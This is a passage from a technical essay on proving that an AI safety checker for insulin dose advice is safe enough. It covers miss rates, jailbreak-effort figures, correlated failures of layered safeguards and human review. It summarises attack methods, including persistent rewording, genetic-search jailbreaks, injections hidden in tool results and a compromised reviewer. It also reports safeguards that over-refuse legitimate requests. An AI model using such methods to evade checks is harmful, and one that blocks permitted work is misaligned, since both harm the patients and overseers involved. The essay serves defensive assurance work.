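The guarded system can change the mix too. Suppose the company improves the assistant so that it stops making nine in ten of its dangerous mistakes, all of them obvious ones that the checker would have caught. Unsafe drafts now arise once every ten days. The checker still misses one every 250 days, as it did with a PFD of 0.004, but that is now one demand in 25, so its PFD has risen to 0.04. Patients are no safer than before, but an engineer who multiplied the new demand rate by the old PFD would conclude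 that they were ten times safer.

Reweighting the miss rates can account for a changed mix of familiar demands, but not for a kind of demand that nobody tested. Bhatti and Vaddina measured a related problem with up to 44 language models and 393 harmful requests in seven categories. They chose the model with the lowest rate of harmful answers on some of the requests, then compared it with the model that did best on the remaining requests. When they split the requests at random, the chosen model's harm rate on the remaining requests was 0.3 to 3 percentage points higher than the best model's. When they held back whole categories, the gap was 4.5 to 11.3 points. These figures measure the effect of choosing a model rather than a safeguard's miss rate, but a company that picks its checker by comparing test scores takes the same risk.

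### Separate estimates for separate situations

One remedy is to keep a failure rate for each situation and combine them only at the end. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, do this for the cameras of automated cars, building on an older idea in software engineering that reliability figures should reflect expected use. Their method has four steps:

1. Engineers divide the operating conditions into situations, such as "fog, at dawn or dusk".
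2. Each situation starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which keeps the estimate away from 0% and 100% when there is little data.
3. Every real success or failure updates the estimate for its situation. If the system is 80% sure that it is raining, it adds 0.8 of the result to the rainy situation and 0.2 to the dry one.
4. The overall estimate weights each situation by how often it occurs.

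The researchers applied this to a detector that had to find people in photographs taken from cars. Over the whole set, it found 16,101 people and missed 8,549, a success rate of about 65%. The rate was also 65% in clear daylight, and 58% on rainy nights. In fog at dawn or dusk, the detector found only five of 22 people, and the method's estimate of the success rate was 25%. The overall rate does not show this drop because only 22 of the nearly 25,000 cases were in those conditions.

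Herd and colleagues treat the fog result mainly as a reason to collect more data, but it already justifies some concern. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for five successes in 22 cases is about 8% to 45%, well below 65%. However, that interval assumes the cases are independent, and several of the 22 people may have appeared in the same photograph.

The starting assumptions hardly matter when there is plenty of data. Replacing the neutral assumption with a very pessimistic or very optimistic one changed the clear-daylight estimate by only 0.02 percentage points, but changed the fog estimate by more than three. Mislabelled situations are a bigger problem. When the researchers mislabelled some clear-daylight results as fog, the fog estimate rose because it was based on so few real cases.

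For the insulin checker, ordinary software could read the insulin type and device from each prescription and count hits and misses separately for every combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Herd and colleagues also acknowledge that their method never discounts old results and does not cover conditions that nobody anticipated or that an adversary creates.

A company that can't predict its future mix could instead show that the miss rate is below 0.001 in every group, because the rate for any mix of those groups would then be below 0.001 too. Four insulins and two devices make eight groups, and testing each on 4,603 drafts takes 36,824 drafts in total. That would occupy one clinician for about a year and a half. Dropping a rare combination from the service and sending those patients to a nurse would often be cheaper than testing it.

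### What a conformal guarantee covers

Some suppliers offer a guarantee that seems to avoid these calculations. Conformal methods choose a safeguard's threshold so that its error rate stays below a chosen limit, whatever model produces the scores. Bista and colleagues used one to limit false alarms in email screening. To limit misses by the insulin checker, the procedure would be:

1. Clinicians collect n unsafe drafts that played no part in training, and the checker scores each one.
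2. The company chooses the highest miss rate it will accept, α, and computes k = α × (n + 1), rounded down.
3. It sets the threshold at the k-th lowest of the n scores.

With 999 drafts and a limit of 1%, k is 10, so the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. The next unsafe draft from real use brings the total to 1,000. If the 1,000 drafts are exchangeable, meaning they were equally likely to arrive in any order, the new draft's score is equally likely to have any rank. The draft gets through only if its score is among the ten lowest, which has a chance of at most 10 in 1,000.

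The proof doesn't require a good checker. A poor one gives some dangerous drafts very low scores, which lowers the threshold and makes the checker block a great many harmless messages. If ten of the 999 drafts scored zero, the guarantee would still hold, but the threshold would be zero and no message would ever reach a patient.

The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because it averages over all the sets of drafts the clinicians might have collected. If the company uses the lowest of 999 scores as its threshold, the guaranteed average miss rate is 1 in 1,000, but for about 37% of such sets the checker's actual miss rate would be higher. Reducing that 37% to 1% takes 4,603 drafts, the same number an ordinary test with no misses would need to support the same claim. The method also averages over kinds of demand, so the misses in a 1% miss rate could all be advice about pumps. Setting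 a separate threshold for each kind solves this if there are enough drafts of each.

Exchangeability is a slightly weaker assumption than independence, but the move from pens to pumps still breaks it. Statisticians can repair the guarantee by giving the pump drafts more weight, but only if they know the new mix of pen and pump drafts and if the old drafts included some about pumps. No one can repair it when an attacker chooses messages because they will score low.

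### Attackers leave no fixed rate to measure

Even an insulin service could be a target. A patient who wants to lose weight by skipping insulin may keep rewording a request until the assistant agrees and the checker lets the answer through. Someone with a grudge could plant instructions in a web page that the assistant reads.

Attackers control q(x), the frequency of each demand. The checker may block everything they try while they are searching. Once they find a message that it always misses, they can send only that message, and the PFD against them is then 1. A measured failure rate therefore reflects how far a particular group of attackers got with the time and skill they had.

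A low success rate per attempt can offer little protection if attackers are able to retry. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the American AI security company Gray Swan, includes a November 2026 contest in which people tried to break the safeguards of 24 models. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If each attempt on GPT-6.1 Terra had an independent 0.3% chance of success, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 231 attempts and a 95% chance in 1,000. Skilled attackers should need fewer attempts because they learn from each failure, but retrying will not produce an output that a model never gives.

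Testing with a fixed list of known attacks does not avoid this problem. In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) had a language model reword a set of attacks, and the share that a filter blocked fell by 15 percentage points for one type and 25 for another. The filter only looked for fixed phrases, so a learned safeguard should cope much better with rewording. Still, a tester who uses published attacks word for word will overestimate almost any safeguard.

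### Measuring effort instead

Evaluators measure how much time, money or skill it takes to defeat a safeguard. They usually look for a universal jailbreak, an attack that works on many different harmful requests. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to defeat the first and more than seven hours to defeat the second. Both attacks sought help with biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects.

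Two systems don't establish a trend, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found the progress very uneven. The talk *State of Jailbreaks*, which covers the same work, gives a range of about 30 minutes to five hours for the latest models from different companies. When AISI published its report, which covers models released up to October 2025, it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. In February 2026, it announced an automated technique that succeeded against the best-defended systems. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI's team later took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

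FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, measures how much money it takes to find an attack that gets past a model's safeguards. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models and counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. An attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every subject cost $58 to find, and one confined to hacking cost $24. FAR.AI found no universal attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000.

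A successful attack is stronger evidence than a failed one. The $58 attack proves that anyone with the same tools can defeat that model for $58 or less. The $14,000 estimate is not a minimum price, because another attacker may know a cheaper way. FAR.AI cautions that the result does not certify a model as secure, and that an expert could find about ten times as many attacks for some models.

Effort figures also go out of date in a way that failure rates do not. In AISI's comparison, the ten-minute attack used a weakness that was already public, while the seven-hour attack had to be newly devised. If someone published the new attack, the next person might need only minutes. A claim about effort therefore also needs to include how soon the company would notice a published attack and repair the safeguard.

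None of these results applies directly to insulin. AISI found that safeguards on most other subjects are much easier to attack than those on biological misuse, so a supplier's work on weapons is poor evidence about dose advice. This service also can't count only universal attacks as failures, because one dangerous answer can injure the patient who receives it. The company would have to hire its own testers, and could then claim, for example, that three experts who knew the written policy each spent 40 hours trying to get a dangerous message delivered and failed. That result measures effort, not probability, so it can't be averaged with the PFD for ordinary patients. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* instead uses effort figures in a separate model of how far safeguards deter real misuse.

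### What remains valid after an update

Buying a newer model does not in itself make attacks harder. AISI compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attack and found almost no relationship (R² = 0.097, where 0 means none and 1 means a perfect fit). A more capable assistant can even be easier to attack if the monitor around it has not improved as well. How much other evidence a company has to replace after an update depends on what it changed:

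| Change | Evidence that still applies | Work to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | Recorded scores; the old limit on misses | Count false blocks at the new threshold |
| Higher threshold | Recorded scores | Count misses again; repeat attack tests |
| Written policy | Drafts and clinicians' labels, if the definition of danger is the same | Run every draft again; repeat attack tests |
| Retrained weights | Labels on drafts not used in the retraining | As above, on fresh drafts |
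| Supplier's new model | Labels | As above, and check cost, speed and repeatability |
| New version of the assistant | Miss rate for each kind of demand | Estimate the new mix; look for new kinds |

Lowering the threshold is the only change that cannot create a miss, because every message that scored above the old threshold also scores above the new one. Recorded scores become weaker evidence if the company uses the same scores to choose a threshold and to report the miss rate at that threshold. It needs one set of drafts for choosing the threshold and another for measuring the miss rate.

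The labelled drafts stay useful longer than any other part of the evidence, but they become a poorer test as developers use them to improve the checker. Developers who see which drafts a version missed will fix those misses, and after several rounds the checker may do better on the old drafts than on new ones. A sensible company keeps the old drafts to check that past faults have not returned, and collects new ones to estimate the probability of failure on demand (PFD).

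It can save some of the clinicians' time by comparing versions on stored conversations. Suppose the old checker blocked 3,000 messages last year and the new one would let 60 of them through. Clinicians would need to read only those 60 to find every danger that the old checker caught and the new one would miss. The comparison can't reveal dangers that both versions let through, so it can only supplement the test on fresh drafts.

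### When small changes move the failures

Some engineers would object that this table is too lenient, because a trained model has no separate parts that a developer can change independently. Adding a sentence about pumps to the written policy may change how the model applies the sentence about missed meals. For the same reason, Morikawa and Matsubara concluded that every retraining requires complete revalidation.

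A new version of the checker can be less safe in use even if its average failure rate is unchanged. Suppose the old checker missed 4 drafts in 1,000, all about pumps, so the company sends every question about pumps to a nurse. The new version also misses 4 in 1,000, but all of them concern concentrated insulin. The PFD is the same in both tests, but the nurse is still reviewing pump questions, so every miss now reaches a patient. Results for each kind of demand would reveal the change, provided the test includes enough drafts of each kind.

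I think the objection is right about any change that can alter the scores, which means everything in the table except the threshold and the assistant. Companies should still update the checker, because one that never changes will become outdated as new insulins and new attacks appear. But updates should be infrequent and large enough to be worth a full test, instead of a stream of small edits that nobody tests properly.

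In the United States, a manufacturer can settle some of this in advance with a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews with the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, the tests and pass marks for each, and the risks the changes could introduce. A change that stays within the authorised plan needs no new submission. UpDoc's clearance included such a plan. A plan for the insulin checker might allow the manufacturer to lower the threshold after counting false blocks, and to release a version retrained on more examples of the four named insulins after a full test on fresh drafts. It would probably exclude adding a fifth insulin, treating children, or switching to a different supplier's model.

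Such a plan limits the paperwork and prevents arguments about which tests are enough. It cannot reduce the number of drafts needed to demonstrate a given failure rate. Only earlier evidence can do that, by raising the assessor's starting confidence in a Bayesian calculation.

A service record is the natural source for that confidence, but the insulin checker's record would be thin. The checker faces about 365 demands a year, and those it misses are the least likely to be recorded. A record of past updates could be more useful. If full tests of 20 updates found that none had made the checker worse, an assessor could be 95% confident that at least 86% of such updates are harmless. This would apply to the next update only if it were of the same sort, and tests too small to detect a modest decline would not count.

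Renting the model adds the risk that the provider will update it without notice. To detect such updates, the company can run the same few hundred drafts through the checker every morning, with settings that make its output repeatable, and look for differences. If an update changes 1% of verdicts, the company has a 95% chance of detecting it on the first day with 300 drafts.

### Finding misses that nobody reports

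Once the service is running, the company knows which messages the checker blocked, but it can't tell a miss from any other delivered message. Complaints are a poor guide to the number of misses because people may notice only some of them. If they notice only one in ten, a checker whose actual PFD is ten times the claimed figure will produce as many noticed misses as the company expected in total.

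The number of blocked messages is hard to interpret as well. If the checker used to stop one unsafe draft a day and now stops one every two days, either the assistant has improved or the checker is missing half of them. Other signals are more informative:

- **Changes in the mix.** Prescriptions would show the move from pens to pumps before anyone was hurt, and the company could recalculate the PFD from the miss rate for each device.
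- **Planted drafts.** Staff put new dangerous drafts into the live system, with a separate lock that prevents delivery, and count how many the checker lets through. Airport screeners face a similar test when software inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of luggage.
- **Harm to patients.** Some patients wear continuous glucose monitors. A clinician could read the recent messages of anyone whose glucose became dangerously low within a few hours of receiving advice.
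- **Repeated attempts.** A user who rewords a request many times after a block may be attacking the checker, or may urgently need an answer. In either case a person should look.

Planted drafts give the fastest warning of a general decline, because the company decides how many demands to create. They have to be new each time, because a repeatable checker will give the same verdict on a draft it has already seen. Reusing a draft can therefore detect a change in the model but not a weakness that was there from the start. Planted drafts also contain only dangers that their writers thought of. Glucose readings can expose an unknown danger, but this evidence arrives after the harm, and it is noisy because people who inject insulin often have low readings for other reasons.

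Detecting attacks requires a different signal, and AISI suggests getting it from continued testing or a programme that pays people to report successful attacks. These would give the developer an up-to-date estimate of the risk, so it can change the safeguards or the service if the risk becomes unacceptable.

### What should withdraw the safeguard

The company should decide before launch which results would make it stop, because after launch it can always find a reason to wait for more data. A single miss need not be a reason to stop, since one is expected about every 250 days under the assurance case.

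The company could have staff plant ten drafts a day, or 300 a month, in the proportions of the current operational profile, and suspend the checker if it misses six or more in a month. A checker with a PFD of 0.004 will miss 1.2 a month on average and has only about a 0.15% chance of missing six or more. A checker whose PFD has risen to 0.02 has a 55% chance of missing that many in any one month, and one at 0.1 is practically certain to. If each draft takes a clinician five minutes, ten take 50 minutes a day.

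Other limits follow from the rest of the case. In the example with pens and pumps, the PFD stays below 0.01, the ceiling for SIL 2, only while pumps account for less than a sixth of demands. The company could stop serving new pump users well before that point. If the morning drafts change without explanation, the company should return the service to the last tested version. If even one message gets past the maximum-dose rule, it should stop dose advice at once, because that message disproves its claim that this could not happen.

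Attacks should be rated by severity, since a trick that works only in the attacker's own conversation is less urgent than one that can reach other patients. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system for jailbreaks in November 2026. The system grades them by what the attacker gains, how widely the attack works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). A company could set a repair deadline for each grade, with immediate suspension for the worst.

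If the company suspends the checker, it must also suspend the assistant's advice, because otherwise every unsafe draft would reach a patient. The service would fall back on fixed emergency instructions and nurses, and a patient who wrote at three in the morning might wait hours for an answer. The company therefore has to know in advance how many nurses it would need, and should practise the switch while the checker is still working. Managers who have no workable fallback will be tempted to explain away the sixth miss instead of suspending the checker.

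## Combining safeguards, and whether they fail together

A company that cannot get its checker's miss rate low enough may add a second checker, usually hoping to multiply the two miss rates. It can do so only if the second checker is no more likely than usual to miss a draft that the first has missed. In that case, if each checker misses 5% of unsafe drafts, both will miss at most 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. Multiplying the rates would also seem to save a lot of testing. Showing with 99% confidence that one checker's PFD is below 0.001 takes 4,603 drafts without a miss. Showing that each of two checkers is below 0.032 takes only 144 drafts, and 0.032 × 0.032 is about 0.001.

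### What correlation does to the miss rate

Let p₁ and p₂ be the two miss rates on the same set of drafts, and let ρ be the correlation between the misses. If the checkers miss independently, ρ is 0. If they always miss the same drafts, it is 1. From the definition of correlation,

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

This is an identity, so it holds for any two checkers that judge the same drafts. If both miss rates are 0.05, the square root is 0.0475. A correlation of 0.6 then adds 0.0285 to the 0.0025 expected if the checkers failed independently, so 3.1% of unsafe drafts get past both. When the first checker misses an unsafe draft, the second also misses it 62% of the time.

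Correlation raises the joint miss rate by a larger factor when the checkers are good. If each misses 1 in 1,000 drafts and their misses are independent, both will miss 1 in a million. A correlation of 0.1 raises that to about 1 in 9,900.

The company can avoid estimating ρ by testing the pair as a single safeguard and counting the drafts that get past both. Supporting a PFD of 0.001 then takes 4,603 drafts again. The second checker may well lower the failure rate, but it does not reduce the testing needed to demonstrate a low one.

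### Why separately built versions fail together

Engineers once hoped that separate teams, working from the same specification without talking to each other, would write programs that failed independently. In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee published a model that explains why they usually don't. Write θ(x) for the chance that a newly written version fails on demand x. Two versions written separately both fail on x with chance θ(x)², and averaging over all demands gives

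P(both fail) = p² + the variance of θ(x)

where p is the average failure rate. The variance is zero only if every demand is equally hard, so in practice the versions fail together more often than p² predicts. Suppose 10% of unsafe drafts are hard and a typical checker misses 41% of them, while it misses 1% of the rest. Its overall miss rate is 5%, but two such checkers both miss 1.7% of drafts, nearly seven times the 0.25% that independence predicts. Repeated runs of one model share failures for the same reason.

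Littlewood and Miller later extended the model to versions built by different methods. If the drafts that are hard for one method are easy for the other, both versions can fail on the same draft less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in 1986. They had 27 programmers at two universities each write a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor missile, then ran each version on a million random inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

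In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI programmers. They obtained 48 working versions from five coding systems in three programming languages. Two or more versions failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the faulty versions made the same geometrical mistake of drawing a circle through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle enclosing them. Of the 158 pairs of faulty versions from different coding systems, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

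Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single version to 131 for a majority vote of three. Much of that gain came from outvoting one version that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the single versions would have averaged about 173.

IEC 61508 allows for shared failures in redundant hardware with a beta factor, β, the share of a device's failures that have a cause in common with its twin. Two pressure sensors might share a power supply, for example, or the same technician might calibrate both wrongly. If each device fails with probability p, then roughly

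P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Engineers estimate β from a checklist that gives credit for measures such as physical separation and the use of different technologies, and the estimate is usually 10% or less. With β at 10%, two devices that each fail 5% of the time both fail about 0.7% of the time. The checklist reflects long experience with sensors and valves, and engineers have no comparable basis for assigning β to a pair of language models.

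### Seven safeguards around one model

Alotaibi and Ahmed (August 2026) made the most careful measurement of whether learned safeguards fail together, in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* They placed seven safeguards around Vicuna 7B, an open model from 2023, and attacked it with 100 harmful requests. Their main attack was a genetic search, which recombined and mutated sentences placed before the request and kept the most successful combinations. In a second attack, a language model read the target's replies and rewrote its own prompts. Both attacks took account of the safeguard they faced.

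| Safeguard | How it works | Success of genetic search | Success of rewriting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that Vicuna finds improbable | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Token-anomaly statistic | Blocks odd-looking strings without using a model | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| Early-layer probe | Classifies Vicuna's internal numbers near the start of processing | 0.75 | 0.21 |
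| Middle-layer probe | Does the same about halfway through | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| Refusal prompt | Adds an instruction that encourages refusal | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| Perturbation aggregator | Runs several scrambled copies of the prompt and takes a majority | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| Guard model | Has a separate language model classify prompts and replies | 0.03 | 0.19 |

Against the genetic search, the guard model was excellent and the refusal prompt was worthless. The second attack got past the guard model 19% of the time, using about a thirtieth of the genetic search's effort. That attack succeeded only 22% of the time with no safeguard, so the guard may have added little protection against it, although attacks on a safeguard had the advantage of starting from prompts that had worked without one. The refusal prompt did best against the second attack. The two safeguards might complement each other, but Alotaibi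 and Ahmed did not attack them together.

They measured three quantities that are easy to confuse:

- whether the same harmful requests get past two safeguards when the attacker tailors a separate prompt to each
- whether two safeguards miss the same prompt, which is what the identity describes
- how often an attack on the whole stack succeeds.

With tailored prompts, the correlations between safeguards other than the guard model ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. These are not strong evidence of shared weaknesses, because some requests are easier to get answered than others even without safeguards. When the same attack was run twice on the unprotected model, success on individual requests had an average correlation of 0.620 between runs. No pair of safeguards exceeded this by more than 0.026, which is well within the noise. After the researchers adjusted for this difference between requests, the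 average correlation between safeguards fell from 0.585 to 0.171.

Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that they cannot attribute the shared failures to any pairing of mechanisms, and they stress that the safeguards are not independent. The cause makes little difference to a company deciding whether to add a layer, because a request that both safeguards miss does as much harm whether they miss it because it is hard or because they share a design flaw.

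Measuring the second quantity showed that several safeguards blocked almost nothing. On 800 shared prompts, the likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none, so their misses overlapped completely. Two others blocked 7 and 30. A company that counts its safeguards without checking what each one blocks could list seven when only one or two work.

Attacks on the combined safeguards succeeded more often than the separate results suggested. Without the guard model, separate attacks got past every one of the six remaining safeguards on 47% of requests, but an attack on the six combined succeeded on 57%. The best of the six let through 65% on its own. With the guard model included, the full stack let through 2%, compared with 3% for the guard model alone.

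The stack of seven safeguards refused 83 of 100 harmless requests. When each safeguard ran separately, they refused 60 between them, so the predicted total for the stack was 60. The other 23 were requests that no safeguard had refused alone. Some safeguards alter what the model generates, and those alterations interact. Overlap between safeguards helps with false refusals, because safeguards that wrongly refuse the same requests block fewer in total than safeguards that each refuse different ones. If the seven had refused independently, the predicted total would have been 81.

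The design has several limits. The two target models, Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B, are small and old, and each attack was a single message. On Llama 2 the genetic search succeeded only about 15% of the time, too rarely to estimate the correlations well. So the method works best on weak safeguards, while a safety case needs evidence about strong ones. An automated grader decided which attacks had succeeded, and a human annotator agreed with only 79% of a sample of its unanimous verdicts. Substituting human labels did not change the main conclusion, however. All the demands came from attackers, so the figures are not miss rates for ordinary patients.

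Who controls each layer also matters. *ChannelGuard* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) traced what stopped each attack on several AI systems. For GPT-5 running on Microsoft's Azure service, none of 90 attacks hidden in tool results or stored memory succeeded, but Azure's own filter stopped 54 of them. An insulin company with a similar arrangement could lose most of its protection by changing hosting provider, even if it left its own code unchanged.

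### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

Most demands on the insulin checker come from ordinary patients, so the company also needs to know how often models make the same errors when nobody is attacking them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

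A checker has only two verdicts, so two checkers that are both wrong about a draft always give the same verdict, and it is more useful to measure how often they are wrong about the same items. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how the sentences in 1,000 pairs were related, such as whether one contradicted the other. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. By the formula for reworded test drafts, this makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of the pairs. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which human annotators disagreed, so some of these shared errors may be defensible readings.

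*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) uses Kohli's result to estimate a beta factor of about 0.46 for AI reviewers that each miss 10% of faults. Under the beta-factor model, 4.6% of faults get past every reviewer, however many there are. The model probably overestimates how often large panels fail together. Fitted to the error rates of Kohli's nine judges, it predicts that all nine would be wrong on about 16% of items, but they were all wrong on 5%.

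Medical evidence on whether models fail together is mixed. *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) tested seven current systems on 32 real patient cases, mostly with X-rays, that doctors had chosen as likely to mislead a model. There were 11 cases that all seven failed. On average, two systems had the same result, pass or fail, on 74.4% of cases, compared with 66.8% if they had failed independently, a correlation of only about 0.2. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), each model's 100 lowest-scoring cases overlapped little with those of other models.

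These results suggest planning for a correlation of 0.2 to 0.4 between checkers from different suppliers until the company has its own measurements. Two checkers that each miss 5% would then both miss between 1.2% and 2.2%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives a reason for more caution, since it found an average error correlation of 0.77 in forecasting between models from three companies. For checkers from the same model family, *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes assuming a correlation as high as 1 unless there is better evidence. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that having different suppliers is weak evidence of independence, and that the correlation needs to be measured again after every update.

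How the company combines the verdicts also matters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. A rule that blocks a draft whenever any checker objects would catch an error that only one checker notices, which a majority vote would miss. However, it would also block every draft that any checker wrongly objects to.

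Two different models can fail together if they read the same faulty information, as *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points out. If a patient's record names ordinary insulin when the patient uses a concentrated kind, both models may approve the same dangerous dose. A gap in the written policy would also affect both.

The assistant and the checker can share errors too. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models, because a judge accepts a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Drafts that clinicians write may not reveal these shared errors. The company should also test the checker on unsafe drafts that the assistant produced, particularly if both models come from the same supplier.

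### A fixed limit behind the checker

The maximum-dose rule can also back up the learned checker. Suppose 60% of unsafe drafts recommend more than the prescribed maximum, and the rule blocks them all. If the learned checker misses 1% of the others, the PFD of the pair is 0.4 × 0.01, or 0.004. The checker must be tested on those other drafts because they are probably harder to catch. A low miss rate on all unsafe drafts could come mainly from catching overdoses that the rule would have blocked.

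The rule catches only overdoses, and it can miss even those if the text gives no figure, as in "take twice what you had at lunch". UpDoc avoids that problem by separating dialogue from dosing, so that software calculates the dose. The rule will also block correct advice if a doctor raised the patient's maximum this morning but the record still has yesterday's figure.

Fixed limits are easier to apply to actions. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, built a system in which one language model reviewed proposed actions on a database, and separate authorisation checks allowed only actions on a permitted list. They then replaced the reviewer with a compromised version that approved everything. Every unsafe action ran without the authorisation checks, and none ran with them. The list matched the researchers' own labels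 on all 60 tasks, so the experiment shows that a correct list works but doesn't show that one is easy to write.

A backstop like this list cannot undo a false block, because it acts only on what the reviewer has already approved. In another of the experiments, forged approvals hidden in documents led the honest reviewer to block 49% of legitimate tasks. A filter that removed the forged approvals cut that rate to 7%.

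### Rules compiled from a written policy

A policy may contain dozens of these rules. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that automates much of the work of writing them. A language model extracts candidate rules from the policy, and ordinary software then checks, repairs or rejects them. Enforcement then involves no model. Whenever an AI agent tries to use a tool, for example to change a booking, the software compares the request with the rules and allows or blocks it.

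In simulated customer service, the share of changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for an airline agent and from 30.8% to 6.9% for a retail agent.

The rejected rules show how a simple safeguard can be dangerous. One policy required the agent to authenticate the user before taking any action. The rule extracted from it blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the authentication tools, so no conversation could proceed. The compiler repaired or rejected 37% of the airline candidate rules for structural defects like this. A well-formed rule can also be wrong. During development, the researchers replayed old conversations and found a rule that refused 95.9% of calls to one tool in conversations where the agent had done its job correctly.

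Even good rules have a cost. On banking tasks with no attack, the agent's success rate fell from 79.2% to 70.8%.

NOMOS controls an agent's actions but not its text. If the insulin assistant could change a pump's settings, a compiled rule could require a recent glucose reading first. The rule could not check whether advice was safe or whether the patient had typed the reading correctly. A service that only gives advice therefore still relies on the learned checker to control most of the hazard.

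### What happens when the checker is unsure or silent

A checker that returns no verdict is simpler to handle, because ordinary software can withhold any message that has not received a verdict within ten seconds, and engineers can test that thoroughly. The patient would then get the fixed emergency instructions, but no single instruction is safe for everyone, since sugar helps a patient with low glucose and harms one with high glucose. The instructions would have to include a glucose measurement and what to do for each result. An outage at the model's supplier would also stop the checker for every patient at once, and the nurses would get all their questions in the same hour.

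Uncertainty is harder to use as a trigger for escalation because a model can be confidently wrong. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, tested 34 models on 200 radiology questions and measured confidence by how consistently a model gave the same answer when asked repeatedly. Average confidence was 94.9% on correct answers and 87.8% on wrong answers that could seriously harm a patient. A rule that escalates only low-confidence verdicts would probably let many dangerous errors through, and raising the confidence threshold to catch them would also escalate many correct verdicts.

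Disagreement between two checkers is another possible trigger, but it cannot reveal an error that both make. Wind and colleagues also combined models in groups of three, and on about 6% of questions all three chose the same wrong answer.

### People as a backup

In many designs, a nurse sees only the messages that the checker escalates. The nurse can release harmless messages, which reduces false blocks, but never sees the harmful messages that the checker missed. Somebody has to read messages that the checker approved to catch those.

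Escalation also produces a tedious queue. If the assistant writes 5,000 messages a day and the checker wrongly escalates 1% of them, the nurse reads about 50 harmless messages for each dangerous one. After a few weeks, the nurse could easily start approving messages without much thought. The company could plant dangerous drafts in the nurse's queue, as it does for the checker, and measure how many the nurse approves.

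Seeing the model's verdict can affect a person's judgment. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which wrong recommendations from a language model reduced doctors' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points, even though the doctors had 20 hours of training in using AI. A person's answer can also influence the model's. In a sample of cases from another trial, the model gave every diagnosis on the clinician's list 48% of the time when it answered after the clinician, compared with 3% when it answered first.

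Amoei and colleagues recommend that clinicians record their own judgment before they see the model's, and that hospitals measure how often both are wrong. In their hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases, the clinician is wrong in 9.5%, the model in 7.5% and both in 1.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71%. Such an audit needs to be large. A hospital might require it to show that joint errors are at most 1.2 times as frequent as they would be under independence. At these error rates, a clinician and a model whose errors were independent would pass that test only 3% of the time with 1,000 cases, and 60% with 20,000.

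Independent review of every message in the insulin service would take too many nurses. Nurses could instead judge a random sample of messages, without seeing the checker's verdict, along with every message in a few high-risk groups, such as patients who have just started using a pump. The company could then claim credit for human review only in the high-risk groups.

### Can one guardrail certify an agent's safety?

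The position paper *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, May 2026) argues that no single guardrail can certify every aspect of an AI agent's safety. Its example is a care robot that must visit three rooms, bring water if needed and leave resting patients undisturbed. Software can check whether the robot's plan respects the rest periods before the robot moves. It needs current information about the building to discover that one room is closed for a medical procedure. The robot's speed near people can be checked only while it is moving.

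The basic point is right, since nobody can verify a fact before it is available. A checker that approves "take 4 units before dinner" at six o'clock cannot detect that the patient will later skip dinner. But this may not require three separate guardrails, because one program could run at all three moments and receive new information each time. Bensalem and colleagues would count this as three stages within one component, which makes their claim true largely by definition. They also cite a benchmark on which none of 16 agents scored above 60% for safety, but acknowledge that such results do not prove the argument. A service that only sends text has no motion to control, so the third stage would matter only if the assistant could operate a pump.

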